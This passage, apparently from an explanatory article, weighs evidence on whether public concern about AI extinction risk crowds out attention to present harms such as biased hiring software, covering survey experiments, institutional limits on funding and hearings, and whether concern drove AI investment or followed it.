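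The experiments measured what people said after reading a few headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect, and people can stay worried about a problem without doing anything about it. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) find that messages from campaigners who emphasise extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

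The main gap in the evidence concerns institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if the public can worry about many things at once, a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analysed manifestos about AI and concluded that the stories in them could narrow the policies governments consider, but they did not measure what governments did.

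It is also hard to tell whether concern about AI led to investment or followed from it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that warnings of extinction created hype and drew investment into AI. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. But people who were already worried had helped to found OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, so concern and investment probably each contributed to the other.

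How much the two concerns compete depends on the policy. Money spent on research into deceptive superintelligence can't also pay for research on biased hiring software. A law that made companies report serious incidents and let in outside auditors could help with both.
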